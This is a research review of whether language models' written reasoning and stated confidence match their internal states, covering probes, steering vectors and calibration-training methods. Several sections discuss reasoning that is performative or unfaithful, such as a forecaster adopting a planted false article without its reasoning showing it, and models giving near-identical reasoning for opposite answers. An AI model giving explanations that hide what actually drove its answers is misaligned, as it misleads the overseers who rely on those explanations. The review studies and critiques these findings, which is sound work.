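In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning with its hidden states. At each step, a probe predicted the model's eventual answer from the hidden states, and another language model tried to identify it from the text alone. On MMLU, the probe often predicted the answer correctly long before the text indicated one. On one history question, the model wrote that it needed to "recall" a term and went through all four options three times, although the probe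 had given the final answer a probability of over 90% from the start. On harder graduate-level science questions, the probe and the second language model improved at about the same rate. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) finds the same kind of mismatch in nine other models, which often kept reasoning after their answer was settled.

Hesitations in the text carry some information about internal confidence. Boppana and colleagues counted how often DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. It did so in 2.0% of the steps in responses where the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90%, and in 4.5% of the steps in other responses. Those other responses made up 59% of the total, so seeing such a moment at one randomly chosen step would raise the probability that a response is among them from 59% to about 76%. However, the probe's confidence is about which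 answer the model will give, not whether that answer is right. Hesitations also sometimes followed a shift in the probe, sometimes preceded one and sometimes had no clear relation to it.

### Removing and inserting evidence

Sarfati and colleagues applied these tests to the confidence of their 8-billion-parameter forecaster. Its prompts contain several news articles, and its reasoning usually discusses them. The researchers made 1,303 removals, each of a single article, and averaged the stated probability over three responses to each prompt. They compared the reasoning texts by their overlap in words and characters. They counted a text as changed only if it differed from the original responses more than those responses differed from one another.

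Of the 460 removals that moved the forecast by more than 0.05, 107 (23%) produced no change in the reasoning by this measure. Across all removals, the rank correlation between the size of the forecast shift and the change in the text was only 0.215. Comparing the explanations before and after a removal would therefore give a reader a poor idea of which articles affected the forecast.

The 23% isn't a reliable estimate of hidden influences, though. If the stated probability varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.066, removing an irrelevant article would move the three-run average by more than 0.05 about 35% of the time, which matches the observed rate of 460 shifts in 1,303 cases. The true variation may be smaller, but some of the 460 shifts are probably due to chance. Noise also affects the text measure, and a small real change in the reasoning can fall below the threshold.

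The results were very different when Sarfati and colleagues inserted a false article, written by Claude Sonnet, into the prompts for 489 questions:

| What the forecaster did | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Adopted the false evidence and cited it | 81.2% |
| Cited the article but resisted it | 14.7% |
| Adopted the false evidence without citing it | 2.5% |

These figures slightly overstate how often the reasoning cites the article, because a question counts as cited if any of three responses mentions it. In single responses, the forecaster left out the article 3.8% of the time when it had adopted the false evidence, which is still far below the omission rates in the hint tests. The prompt invites the forecaster to use the articles, so citing one is part of the task, whereas a hint in the metadata is not a legitimate reason for an answer. But a citation doesn't show how much the article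 changed the forecast, so an explanation could mention all five articles without indicating that one of them accounts for most of the forecast.

A probe of the forecaster's hidden states, trained to estimate whether the forecast is correct, tracked these shifts better than the text did. The size of the shifts in the probe's estimate had a rank correlation of 0.565 with the size of the shifts in stated probability, and the two moved in the same direction in 84% of cases. The comparison with 0.215 isn't quite fair, because the 0.565 figure also includes the false articles. If those articles moved the forecasts by widely varying amounts, that alone could raise the correlation.

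The 107 cases where the reasoning didn't change are more telling, because the probe still moved in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5% of them. Calling the probe a lie detector, as Sarfati and colleagues do, is too strong. It can show that something has changed, but not which article was responsible. Chance differences between responses could also move both the probe and the forecast.

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested eight models on factual questions while a document in the prompt gave a wrong answer. In 71 cases, the same model followed the document under one instruction and rejected it under another. The reasoning for opposite answers was almost as similar (0.784, where 1 is identical) as the reasoning for matching answers (0.817). For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recited the same facts about the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki in two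 responses, but partly accepted the document's claim that he was a politician in one and rejected it in the other. It gave a confidence of 4 out of 5 both times.

Part of this similarity comes from the method, which deletes phrases such as "the document says" before comparing texts. Those phrases would show which source a model relied on. Jeripity Venkata argues that overseers should read the confidence ratings instead of the arguments. On obscure subjects, the ratings did correlate with whether the model had known the fact beforehand. But the correlation was only 0.134, which explains about 2% of the variation, so the ratings are hardly a better guide.

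### Confidence without the reasoning

If the reasoning produces the stated confidence, skipping it should change the number. Sarfati and colleagues tested this with a 32-billion-parameter version of their forecaster. They inserted an empty reasoning block, which made the model answer immediately, and averaged its stated confidence over ten attempts at each question. The averages with and without reasoning had a rank correlation of 0.90 and were close in value. On two sets of questions from another news source, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.78.

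When the model had to skip the reasoning, it gave its usual answer on only 67% of the questions. So on many of the others, it seems to have stated a similar confidence in a different answer, which suggests that stated confidence mostly reflects the question. Sarfati and colleagues reached a similar view after trying to use stated confidence to decide which questions could skip the reasoning. It helped little because it tracks how hard a question is, not whether reasoning would change the answer.

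The reasoning added only 1.9 percentage points of accuracy on the main test set, so in this model it had little effect on the forecast or the confidence. The explanation could still be accurate if the considerations in it are the ones the model had already taken from the prompt. But reading it can't show that the stated confidence came from the written steps, because the stated confidence is nearly the same without them.

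### The solve-and-rate reversal

Miao and Ungar claim instead that reasoning strongly affects stated confidence and makes it worse. They prompted Qwen2.5-7B for a confidence rating alone and, separately, for both a rating and a solution. For each prompt, they calculated a confidence direction and an accuracy direction from differences between average hidden states. The cosine between the two directions rose to the +0.26 mentioned earlier with the rating-only prompt, and fell as low as −0.63 with the joint prompt. They call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that the model wrongly treats the effort of solving a hard problem as a sign of competence.

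The experiment doesn't test that explanation. Miao and Ungar's joint prompt, printed in their appendix, has the model rate its confidence before solving the problem. They also record the hidden states at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, so no reasoning could have contaminated the rating. The reversal can show only that a prompt for both tasks puts the model in a different state from a prompt for one.

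Some of that difference may be trivial. The rating-only prompt ends with "Confidence:", so the model is about to write a number, while the joint prompt ends with instructions for formatting the solution. The two extremes also come from different layers (+0.26 from layer 21 and −0.63 from layer 15), although the cosine was negative at every layer with the joint prompt.

A negative cosine doesn't necessarily mean that the model is more confident when it is less accurate. Suppose the hidden state holds two numbers, one for how familiar a topic is and one for how long the problem is. High-confidence questions are more familiar and longer than low-confidence ones, with a difference of (0.2, 0.6). High-accuracy questions are more familiar and shorter than low-accuracy ones, with a difference of (0.3, −0.5). Both confidence and accuracy rise with familiarity, but the cosine between the two differences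 is −0.65 because confidence rises with length while accuracy falls.

A proper test would compare the calibration of the model's confidence ratings when it solves the problem first and when it doesn't. Miao and Ungar report that steering the model's confidence lowers its accuracy when it answers and rates its confidence in the same response. This effect of steering on reasoning is a good reason to ask for the rating in a separate pass, but it doesn't show how reasoning affects confidence.

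### Does reasoning improve calibration?

In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) prompted models to solve a question and assess their confidence step by step before choosing one of ten confidence levels. They compared six reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on six datasets. The reasoning models had a better ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 comparisons.

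The published tables give identical results in every column for QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B in thinking mode. These are different models, so one set is probably a copying error. Leaving out either model reduces the count to 27 of 30, which is still a clear result. The duplication matters because Qwen3-32B can run with or without long reasoning, which would have made it the cleanest comparison.

In a further experiment, Yoon and colleagues showed non-reasoning models three examples of long, exploratory reasoning and asked them to reason in the same way. On TriviaQA, GLM-4-32B's ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and its AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.80, while its accuracy barely changed (78% to 80%). The model had become less overconfident and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. In other cases, the improvement was mostly in calibration. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had a much lower ECE than its non-reasoning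 counterpart on TriviaQA (0.042 against 0.129), but nearly the same AUROC (0.78 against 0.77).

Making a model reason longer by adding "Wait" to the end of the text didn't reliably improve its calibration further. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) finds that reasoning makes vision-language models, which take images as well as text, more overconfident. However, that study measures token probabilities, which are less useful once the reasoning has determined the answer. Reasoning could make token probabilities a worse guide to correctness while making stated confidence a better one.

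Yoon and colleagues also edited the reasoning of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and had the model state its confidence again. These are the results on TriviaQA, where accuracy stayed between 70% and 73%:

| Reasoning the model received | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.78 |
| Without the assessment of its own confidence | 0.063 | 0.76 |
| Without hedges such as "I think" | 0.109 | 0.84 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.73 |
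| None | 0.150 | 0.69 |

This is the best evidence that the written reasoning helps produce the stated confidence, since changing the text changed the number. It seems to conflict with the forecasting result, where skipping the reasoning hardly mattered. The difference may be because a forecasting model already has its evidence in the prompt, while a model answering a trivia question has to recall its evidence as it writes.

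Explicitly discussing confidence contributed little. Removing the alternatives hurt calibration most, which is unsurprising because it left the model with a one-sided argument for its answer. Without the hedges, the model became more overconfident but separated right answers from wrong ones better. The hedges had lowered its confidence by roughly the right amount overall, but often on answers that did not warrant doubt. That fits the June 2026 finding that reasoning training makes models sound more cautious without making them less confident internally. An "I think" in the reasoning may therefore be one of the real causes of a lower stated confidence, yet give the reader little reason to doubt that particular answer.

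## Can steering hidden states correct the stated confidence?

Steering can bring a model's stated confidence much closer to its accuracy. In one experiment, it cut Mistral-7B's calibration error on mathematics problems from 35 percentage points to 3. But much of the improvement in such experiments seems to come from lowering confidence that was too high overall, which simpler methods also do. The method behind the Mistral result also needs a probe that already estimates confidence better than the model states it.

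### How to make a steering vector

A steering vector for confidence is the average hidden state in high-confidence cases minus the average in low-confidence cases. It is hard to find cases that differ only in confidence. If all the high-confidence cases were easy questions, the vector would also contain the difference between easy and hard questions.

Miao and Ungar therefore compare hidden states from different versions of the same question. They present each question in eleven versions, ten with a note about how confident to be and one without, and ask the model to rate its confidence without solving the problem. For each question, they subtract the average hidden state for ratings below 25% from the average for ratings above 75%. The steering vector is the mean of these differences over all questions with both kinds of rating.

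They then scale the vector to the average length of the hidden states at that layer. Suppose hidden states consisted of two numbers and the mean difference was (0.03, 0.04), which has a length of 0.05. Dividing by that length gives (0.6, 0.8). If the average hidden state has a length of 10, multiplying by 10 gives the scaled vector, (6, 8). While the model writes its rating, the researchers add α times this vector to the hidden state at each new token. A positive α raises the stated confidence and a negative α lowers it.

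At α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as a typical hidden state, which is a large change. If the vector is at right angles to the original hidden state, the cosine between the original and edited states is 1/√(1 + α²), or 0.89. At α = 2, the strongest setting Miao and Ungar try, the cosine is 0.45. In Gemma 3 27B, the hidden states that Kumaran and colleagues edited normally had cosines of at least 0.998 with one another. This comparison is rough because the model and token were different, but strong steering probably takes a model well outside its usual range.

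### A different strength for each question

Using the same α for every question can correct a model's average confidence, but hard questions need lower stated confidence than easy ones. Miao and Ungar choose α separately for each question, in two stages.

First, their accuracy probe reads the hidden state at the end of the question. They adjust its reading with isotonic regression, and the result is the target, the confidence that the model ought to state. Second, they look up which α should produce that target. To do this, they steer the model on a set of validation questions at strengths from −2 to 2 and record the average stated confidence at each one. This gives a dose-response curve, which they read backwards. Here is part of the curve for Llama-3.1-8B on the MATH dataset:

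| α | −0.75 | −0.50 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 18% | 29% | 37% | 45% | 55% | 71% | 86% |

A target of 60% lies between the values for 0.25 and 0.50, and drawing a straight line between them gives an α of about 0.33. (Miao and Ungar fit a smooth curve instead.)

The curve is an average over questions, so α depends only on the target and not on what the model would have stated without steering. Suppose two questions both have a target of 60%, and the unsteered model states 90% on one and 30% on the other. Both get an α of 0.33, which pushes both numbers up, although the first should come down. This differs from their description of the method as steering overconfident questions down and underconfident ones up. The method works best when the model states similar confidence on most questions, or when the steering is strong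 enough to override the differences.

The curve can also be too steep to reliably find the α that produces a given confidence. Miao and Ungar applied vectors from base models, which have had only pretraining, to the versions trained to follow instructions. In the instruction-tuned Llama, average confidence was 86% at α = −0.25 and 39% at α = −0.50. Between those values, an error of 0.1 in α shifts the stated confidence by about 19 points.

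### What the two-stage method achieves

These are the results on MATH, in percentage points. The average error is the mean gap between stated confidence and empirical accuracy on individual questions.

| Model | ECE, unsteered | ECE, steered | Reduction in ECE | Average error, unsteered | Average error, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 | 3.7 | 4.0× | 20.2 | 10.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.1 | 3.3 | 10.6× | 40.0 | 9.3 |
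| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 | 10.7 | 3.4× | 36.9 | 11.8 |

The paper summarises the reduction in ECE as 4–7×, but its results range from 3.4× to 10.6×. The average error fell less, by a factor of 1.9 to 4.3, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in ECE but not in the average. A typical steered rating is still about 10 points off.

Each steered rating is the average of 50 responses, so a user who asks once would get a noisier rating. If single responses varied around their average with a standard deviation of 0.2, the noise would add 0.04 to the Brier score, which is only 0.024 for the steered Llama. That score is low partly because Miao and Ungar measure it against the model's accuracy over 50 separate solutions, so it can't be compared with Brier scores measured against single answers.

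The model also rates its confidence in a separate pass, without seeing a solution, so the rating can't help a user decide which of several solutions to trust.

The unsteered baseline is weak. Miao and Ungar use graded answers to fit the probe and again to adjust its readings, but don't adjust the unsteered ratings. A fairer baseline would rescale those ratings using the same graded answers. For Qwen, by a rough estimate, about two thirds of the improvement could come from stating the average accuracy for every question. Steering lowered the Brier score from 0.167 to 0.035. The best probe explained 55% of the variation in accuracy. If the steered ratings are about as accurate as the probe, 0.035 represents the remaining 45%, and the total variation is about 0.078, which would be the Brier score for that constant rating.

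The steering vector transfers fairly well. A vector made from MATH moved Llama's average confidence on TriviaQA from 6% at α = −0.75 to 77% at α = 0.75. But the average without steering was 24% in this experiment and 48% in another test of the same model and dataset. If the starting point varies this much between set-ups, a dose-response curve measured in one may give the wrong steering strengths in another. The target confidences may be wrong too, since Xi and colleagues' trivia probe was badly calibrated on mathematics. Miao and Ungar report the calibration of the full method only on MATH.

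### Steering with prompts

Miao and Ungar also compare their method with *SteerConf*, in which Zhou and colleagues steer the model by prompting alone. The model answers each question five times, under instructions that range from very cautious to very confident, and states a confidence each time. The final confidence is a product:

*s* = *μ* × (share of responses with the most common answer) × 1 / (1 + *σ*/*μ*)

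*μ* is the mean of the five stated confidences and *σ* is their standard deviation. Suppose the confidences are 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, and four of the five answers agree. The mean is 0.72 and the standard deviation is 0.19, so the last factor is 0.79 and the final confidence is 0.72 × 0.8 × 0.79 = 0.45. The final confidence can't exceed the mean, which suits overconfident models. The second factor, the share of answers that agree, estimates internal confidence from a small sample, so the method takes some of the model's internal uncertainty into account without access to its hidden states.

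With chain-of-thought prompts, *SteerConf* reduced GPT-3.5's average ECE over seven datasets from 29.8 to 12.7 points. GPT-4's fell from 10.7 to 7.2, and its AUROC rose from 0.655 to 0.811. Some of this improvement comes from asking more than once. On five datasets, sampling GPT-3.5 five times with the same prompt and using the agreement among the answers raised AUROC from 0.56 to 0.73, and *SteerConf* reached 0.75. The varied instructions added more for LLaMA3-70B, where repeated sampling raised AUROC from 0.57 to 0.65 and *SteerConf* reached 0.75.

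The method did much worse in Miao and Ungar's test. It reduced ECE to 24.3 points for Mistral and 19.5 for Qwen, but raised it from 14.9 to 46.3 for Llama. Zhou and colleagues designed the method for chat models, but the models in this test appear to be base models, which are worse at following instructions such as "be very cautious".

Asking for a confidence rating in a separate pass doesn't require access to hidden states either. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* tested this on LLaMA-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o and found that it improved calibration on difficult tasks.

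### Turning down the components that raise the number

Zhao and colleagues edit the ten components that contributed most to inflated ratings, and only at the last token before the rating. In *mean ablation*, they replace each component's output with its average over many examples. In steering, they multiply a vector by a strength α, from 0 to 1, and subtract the result from the component's output. The vector is the component's average output when the model rates its own wrong answer, minus its average output when the correct answer is substituted. They use the same α for every question and don't set a target for each one.

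Their best result, an ECE of 0.018, comes from ablation in Llama-3.2-3B on PopQA. The ablated model's Brier score was 0.161. If it got about 20% of the questions right, stating 20% confidence in every answer would score about the same. That accuracy is realistic for a model of this size, since the larger Llama-3.1-8B got 23.5% of PopQA questions right in a separate study by Meta researchers. If the ablated model also got 23.5% right, stating that confidence every time would give a worse score of 0.180, so the model's ratings would contain a little information about which answers are right. Ablation may itself remove such information, because it makes ten influential components produce the same output for every question.

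On MMLU, even the best steering left Brier scores close to 0.25, the score a model would get by always stating 50% confidence, whatever its accuracy. Llama-3.2-3B did slightly better than that, at 0.242, and Qwen2.5-3B did worse, at 0.263.

The Brier scores also suggest that steering mostly lowers all the ratings together. If a model is overconfident by the same amount at every level, the calibration term of its Brier score is the square of its ECE. Lowering all its ratings by the same amount would then reduce the Brier score by the same amount as the squared ECE. The observed reductions nearly match:

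| Model and dataset | Fall in Brier score with the best steering | Fall in squared ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.023 | 0.024 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MMLU | 0.047 | 0.044 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, NQ-open | 0.254 | 0.249 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, NQ-open | 0.326 | 0.293 |

This is approximate, because the overconfidence isn't the same at every level. But it leaves little room for better separation of right and wrong answers, except perhaps in the last row.

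The effect of stronger steering fits the same explanation. For Qwen2.5-3B on NQ-open, ECE was 0.201 at α = 0.4, 0.103 at 0.6 and 0.201 again at 0.8. Zhao and colleagues suggest that strong steering disrupts other useful calculations or magnifies errors in the steering direction. A simpler possibility is that strong steering lowers the ratings too far.

#### Platt scaling does better

If steering mainly shifts the ratings, rescaling them afterwards should work about as well. Zhao and colleagues made this comparison, fitting Platt scaling on half of the answers and testing it on the other half. These are the ECEs:

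| Model and dataset | Unadjusted | Ablation | Best steering | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 0.568 | 0.018 | 0.020 | 0.008 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, NQ-open | 0.555 | 0.374 | 0.103 | 0.016 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.176 | 0.166 | 0.074 | 0.026 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, NQ-open | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.088 | 0.036 |

Platt scaling beats steering every time, even though the comparison favours steering, whose best strength was chosen using results on the full dataset. Platt scaling's low ECEs have the same weakness as those from ablation. When the original ratings contain little information, it gives nearly every answer the average accuracy as its confidence, which is well calibrated but doesn't help tell correct answers from wrong ones.

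Zhao and colleagues present the drop in ECE as further evidence that these components cause the inflated ratings, not as an improvement on such methods. The drop does show that the components affect the ratings, but its size adds little to that evidence, because almost any edit that lowers a very overconfident model's ratings will reduce its ECE.

The steering results also held in a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B. On PopQA, its ECE was 0.647 without steering and 0.068 with steering at α = 0.6. On NQ-open, the figures were 0.626 and 0.109. Ablation was less reliable, reducing ECE to 0.155 on PopQA but only to 0.615 on NQ-open.

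### Steering hedges instead of numbers

The Meta study, *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025), steers the wording of the answer itself to match the model's internal uncertainty instead of its accuracy.

A judge model scores how uncertain each answer sounds. The steering vector is the average hidden state for questions with uncertain-sounding answers minus the average for questions with certain-sounding ones. Because the two groups contain different questions, the vector may partly reflect difficulty, unlike Miao and Ungar's. Adding it to the hidden states made the answers of all three models tested sound more uncertain, and a vector made from TriviaQA also worked on two other datasets.

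To measure internal uncertainty, the researchers sample several answers, group those with the same meaning and calculate the entropy of the groups. This *semantic entropy* is 0 if all the answers agree and rises as they spread over more meanings. The researchers rescale it to run from 0 to 1, then set the steering strength by subtracting the uncertainty the wording already expresses, up to a cap. For example, if the internal uncertainty is 0.8 and the wording expresses 0.1, the strength is 0.7, unless the cap is lower. If the wording expresses more uncertainty than the model has internally, the strength is 0, so the method can add hedges but not remove them. It steers only answers that a separate classifier flags as likely hallucinations.

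The subtraction again involves mismatched scales. With ten samples, an even split between two answers has an entropy of 0.69, and ten different answers have an entropy of 2.30. If 2.30 is the top of the scale, the even split gets an internal uncertainty of only 0.30, although a reader would call it a toss-up.

Averaged over TriviaQA, NQ-open and PopQA, these were the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Type of response | Before | After |
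|---|---|---|
| Right | 48.5% | 46.4% |
| Wrong and confident | 32.4% | 22.3% |
| Wrong but hedged | 0% | 3.4% |
| Declined to answer | 19.1% | 27.9% |

Confident errors fell by 10.1 points. About two thirds of that drop came from the model declining to answer, and one third came from it hedging its wrong answers. The model lost roughly one right answer for every three wrong ones it stopped giving. This may well be worthwhile, but Ji and colleagues set out to make the model express degrees of uncertainty, and the method mostly makes it abstain more.

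In a control experiment, the researchers replaced the steering vector with random vectors of similar strength:

| Dataset | Confident errors before | With random vectors | With the steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 23.3% | 20.1% | 19.0% |
| NQ-open | 40.2% | 35.2% | 26.2% |
| PopQA | 33.7% | 28.8% | 21.6% |

Random disturbance achieved about three quarters of the improvement on TriviaQA and about two fifths on the other datasets. Part of the benefit therefore comes from disturbing answers that the classifier has flagged as probably wrong. The rest is specific to the steering direction and is substantial on NQ-open and PopQA.

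The method brought wording closer to internal uncertainty. The correlation between the two rose from 0.34 to 0.55 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.28 to 0.60 in Mistral-7B, but only from 0.32 to 0.39 in Qwen2.5-7B. Sampling several answers to every question takes a lot of compute, but when probes estimated both kinds of uncertainty instead, confident errors in Llama-3.1-8B fell only from 23.3% to 22.3% on TriviaQA and from 33.7% to 29.7% on PopQA.

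Success with hedges doesn't guarantee success with numbers, as Mazzaccara and colleagues found when they strengthened uncertainty features in Qwen3-4B.

### When steering fails

Steering is often unreliable for individual inputs. Earlier research found that a vector with the intended effect on average may have no effect, or the opposite effect, on some inputs. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 behaviors in Llama 2-7B-Chat. Steering was more reliable when the hidden-state differences used to compute the vector all pointed in similar directions, and when hidden states with and without the behavior were well separated along the vector. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) also uses such separation to predict whether a vector will work. The two-stage method's dose-response curve may therefore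 be right on average but wrong for a particular question.

Steering can't always change a quantity that a probe can read. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) took hidden states from earlier layers, converted them to tokens the way the model does after its last layer, and checked whether this produced the right word. Across 24 pairs of concepts, the results predicted the effect of steering, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. At layer 15 of Gemma-2-2B, a nonlinear probe could recover the right word for most prompts, but the model's own conversion couldn't, and steering there had no effect. The experiments used one-token answers, so the results may not apply to longer text.

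Billa's results suggest that confidence ratings are easy to steer because they are short number tokens. Steering works when the added vector favours the desired tokens in the final conversion from hidden state to token probabilities. Miao and Ungar steer at late layers, such as layer 24 of Llama's 32, so their vector might make high numbers more likely without changing any assessment of the problem. One could test this by adding the vector while the model rates the problem's *difficulty* from 0 to 100. The rating should fall if the vector represents confidence and rise if it favours high numbers.

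Steering can also harm the rest of the output. Braun notes that strong steering degrades the text, and Billa measured how much steering changed the model's predictions on 50 unrelated prompts. For arithmetic in Gemma-2-2B, the intended effect per unit of unwanted change was 0.84 at the best layer and 0.09 at the middle layer, a common default. Miao and Ungar protect the model's solutions from this harm by using a separate pass, and Zhao and colleagues do so by applying their edits only when the model produces the rating. Ji and colleagues can't avoid the harm this way, because the hedges they want are part of the answer.

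### Why not print the probe's reading?

The two-stage method steers the model until it states roughly the number that the probe has already estimated. A developer could display the probe's estimate instead. That would take one weighted sum over a hidden state the model has already calculated, rather than another 50 responses and a dose-response curve. Both options require access to the hidden states.

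Displaying the estimate should usually be more accurate too. Write *p* for the probe's reading, *a* for the model's accuracy on the question and *s* = *p* + *e* for the steered rating, where *e* is the amount by which steering misses its target. If *e* is unrelated to the probe's own error, then

mean (*s* − *a*)² = mean (*p* − *a*)² + mean *e*².

Steering then only adds error. It could do better than the probe if *e* tended to correct the probe's mistakes. This is possible in principle because some of the model's own judgement remains after steering and might include information that the probe missed. But Miao and Ungar found that this judgement was only weakly related to accuracy. They compare steering with token probabilities, unsteered ratings and *SteerConf*, but not with the probe's reading, the most important baseline here.

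The best argument for steering is that confidence affects more than the printed number. A model might write "The capital is definitely Sydney" above a printed confidence of 40%, leaving the reader to decide which to believe. It might also go on to build a long argument on that answer. Adjusting only the printed number wouldn't make the model hedge or abstain. If steering changed an internal state that governs the whole response, the model could hedge the claim, decline to answer or look for more evidence. There is some evidence for this. Steering Gemma 3 27B towards low confidence made it decline far more questions, and Ji and colleagues' steering changed both hedging and abstention.

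This is a good argument for steering in general, but it doesn't support the two-stage method in its present form. Miao and Ungar steer only in a pass that produces a rating, so the answer the user reads is unchanged. Steering while the model answers would produce the wider effects, but also the loss of accuracy that led them to separate the two passes.

Putting the probe's estimate in the prompt can also produce wider effects, with less work than steering. The model could read that it has a 40% chance of being right and write its answer accordingly. Steering would be worth the extra work if, at the same accuracy, it made the wording or the decision to answer follow the estimate more closely than prompting does.

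### Is the steered rating faithful?

Whether steering improves faithfulness, in the sense of agreement, depends on the target. Ji and colleagues target semantic entropy, a measure of the model's own uncertainty, so the higher correlation is a gain in faithfulness. But their method can't catch an error the model repeats in every sample, because the semantic entropy is then 0.

Miao and Ungar steer stated confidence toward accuracy. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, the perfect target would be 0%, but a faithful rating would be 100%. They describe their method as closing a "faithfulness gap", but ECE and the Brier score against accuracy can't show whether it does. They could check this with the 50 solutions they generated for each problem, using the share that agree on the most common answer as an estimate of internal confidence. Comparing the ratings with that share before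 and after steering would show whether the ratings had become more faithful or only more accurate.

The two-stage method adds an external causal path from the model's hidden state to its stated confidence, and it can weaken the model's own path. Stronger steering makes the stated confidence depend less on what the model would have said without it.

Zhao and colleagues' steering could in principle do better on this count. It supplies no outside estimate and subtracts the same vector for every question, so any differences between ratings still come from the model. If these components mask a good internal estimate, weakening them should make the ratings depend more on that estimate and so separate right from wrong answers better. Rescaling can't do that, so a clear rise in AUROC after steering would be strong evidence that the edit had corrected the model's own report. The Brier scores on MMLU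 and for Llama on NQ-open give little sign of such a rise.

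## Can training teach a model to state its internal estimate?

Steering requires access to the hidden states and extra computation on every answer. Training changes the model's weights, so the model states its new confidence without intervention, even to users who see only text. Several training methods greatly improve calibration, but whether they also improve faithfulness depends on the training target. Some use an answer key to train the stated number to match correctness, while others train it to match one of the model's own signals, such as agreement among its sampled answers or a probe's output.

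### Adding confidence to the reward

An ordinary right-or-wrong reward ignores the stated confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a Brier penalty to it. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. With *y* = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

*y* − (*s* − *y*)².

If an answer has probability *q* of being right and the model states confidence *s*, the expected reward is *q*² − (*s* − *q*)². The model does best by stating *s* = *q*, which gives an expected reward of *q*². This is highest for the answer most likely to be right, so calibration does not reduce accuracy at the optimum.

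This depends on both the correctness reward and the Brier penalty. With the Brier penalty alone, a deliberately wrong answer stated at 0% confidence scores as well as a right answer stated at 100%. Replacing the Brier penalty with a logarithmic one also fails, although both are proper scoring rules. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated at 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while an answer certain to be wrong, stated at 0%, would earn 0.

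Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets:

| Training | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
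| None after pretraining | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, plus a separate classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR's accuracy on HotpotQA was 62.1%, against 63.0% with the ordinary reward. The classifier is a second language model trained to judge the first one's answers, so RLCR matched or beat it using one model instead of two. On mathematics, however, the classifier ranked answers better (AUROC 0.78 against 0.67) at the same ECE. RLCR's ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets is still high.

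RLCR models write an analysis of their uncertainty before stating a number. Telling the model to skip this analysis raised its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the ordinarily trained model to write one lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the gain came from the reward.

Xi and colleagues tried a similar reward on Qwen3-14B without success. Over 437 training steps, average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93, while accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. They tuned these runs only lightly, so this isn't strong evidence against the method. The runs may have failed because reinforcement learning can only reinforce numbers the model samples, and this model rarely stated low ones.

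ConfTuner avoids that problem by training every possible number at once. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, have the model answer, read off the probability *p_i* that it gives to each confidence *i* from 0 to 100, and minimise

Σ *p_i* (*y* − *i*/100)².

After a wrong answer, the loss penalizes probability on "95" by 0.90 and probability on "5" by almost nothing, even if the model would never have sampled "5". The expected loss is lowest when the model puts all the probability on the whole percentage closest to its chance of being right. Average ECE over five datasets fell from 0.277 to 0.108 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.439 to 0.188 for Ministral-8B, but only from 0.378 to 0.287 for Qwen2.5-7B.

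### Does calibration training cost accuracy?

RLCR may still slow learning before it reaches its optimum. At stated confidence *s*, a right answer earns a reward of 2*s* − *s*² and a wrong one −*s*², a difference of 2*s*. Once a model has learned to state 10% confidence on a hard question, that difference is only 0.2, compared with 1 under the ordinary reward. Training algorithms that rescale rewards within a group of attempts partly offset this smaller difference.

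In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that in an overconfident model, the changes that improve accuracy conflict with those that improve calibration. But in their proof, they treat accuracy as fixed when calculating how to improve calibration. Raising accuracy also narrows an overconfident model's calibration gap, and if the loss is the squared gap, accounting for that effect removes the conflict.

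Their method, DCPO, gives separate rewards to separate parts of the response. The reasoning and answer tokens get the usual *y*. The confidence tokens get

−|*s* − (λ*g* + (1 − λ)*y*)|,

where *g* is the share of right answers in a group of eight attempts at the same question and λ sets the balance between that share and the single outcome. Each reward updates the model only through its own tokens, though both parts still share the same weights.

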